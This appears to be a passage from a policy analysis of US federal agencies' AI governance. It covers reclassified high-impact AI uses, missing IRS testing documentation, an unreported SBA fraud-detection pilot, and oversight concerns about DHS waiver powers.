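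Other agencies stopped labeling some AI uses high-impact. The Department of Energy decided that two general office assistants weren't high-impact, which is plausible. Brookings identified 32 uses that had counted as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but were no longer high-impact in 2025. Nine were law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. These agencies weren't necessarily evading the rules, because the wording of the category had changed. Of the riskier uses that Brookings could match, 85% kept their status.

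Missing test documents don't prove that nobody did the testing, but without them an outsider can't tell a good test from a bad one or from no test at all. An inspector general looked at five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found no testing documents for four of them, although staff said they had checked the data. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency promised to finish its impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

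The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general identified a pilot that appeared to qualify, which was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers had said the pilot wasn't high-impact, although its model might flag loans as fraudulent (Bracken 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Detecting fraud in government services is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so this looks like a clear mistake, and it took someone outside the project to find it. IRS policy allows officials to review and override a finding that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact.

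By contrast, the new DHS directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that these waivers involve no independent privacy or civil-rights review and never expire.

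The directive also requires DHS to share its models across the department and the wider government. Bowman warns that one office will pick up a model that another office reviewed for a different mission. Under OMB's memorandum, a significant change of purpose counts as a modification, and the impact assessment for a high-impact use must explain how the agency will reassess the system after a modification. That requirement should survive a DHS waiver, because waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, but the official who grants the waiver also decides whether it is consistent.
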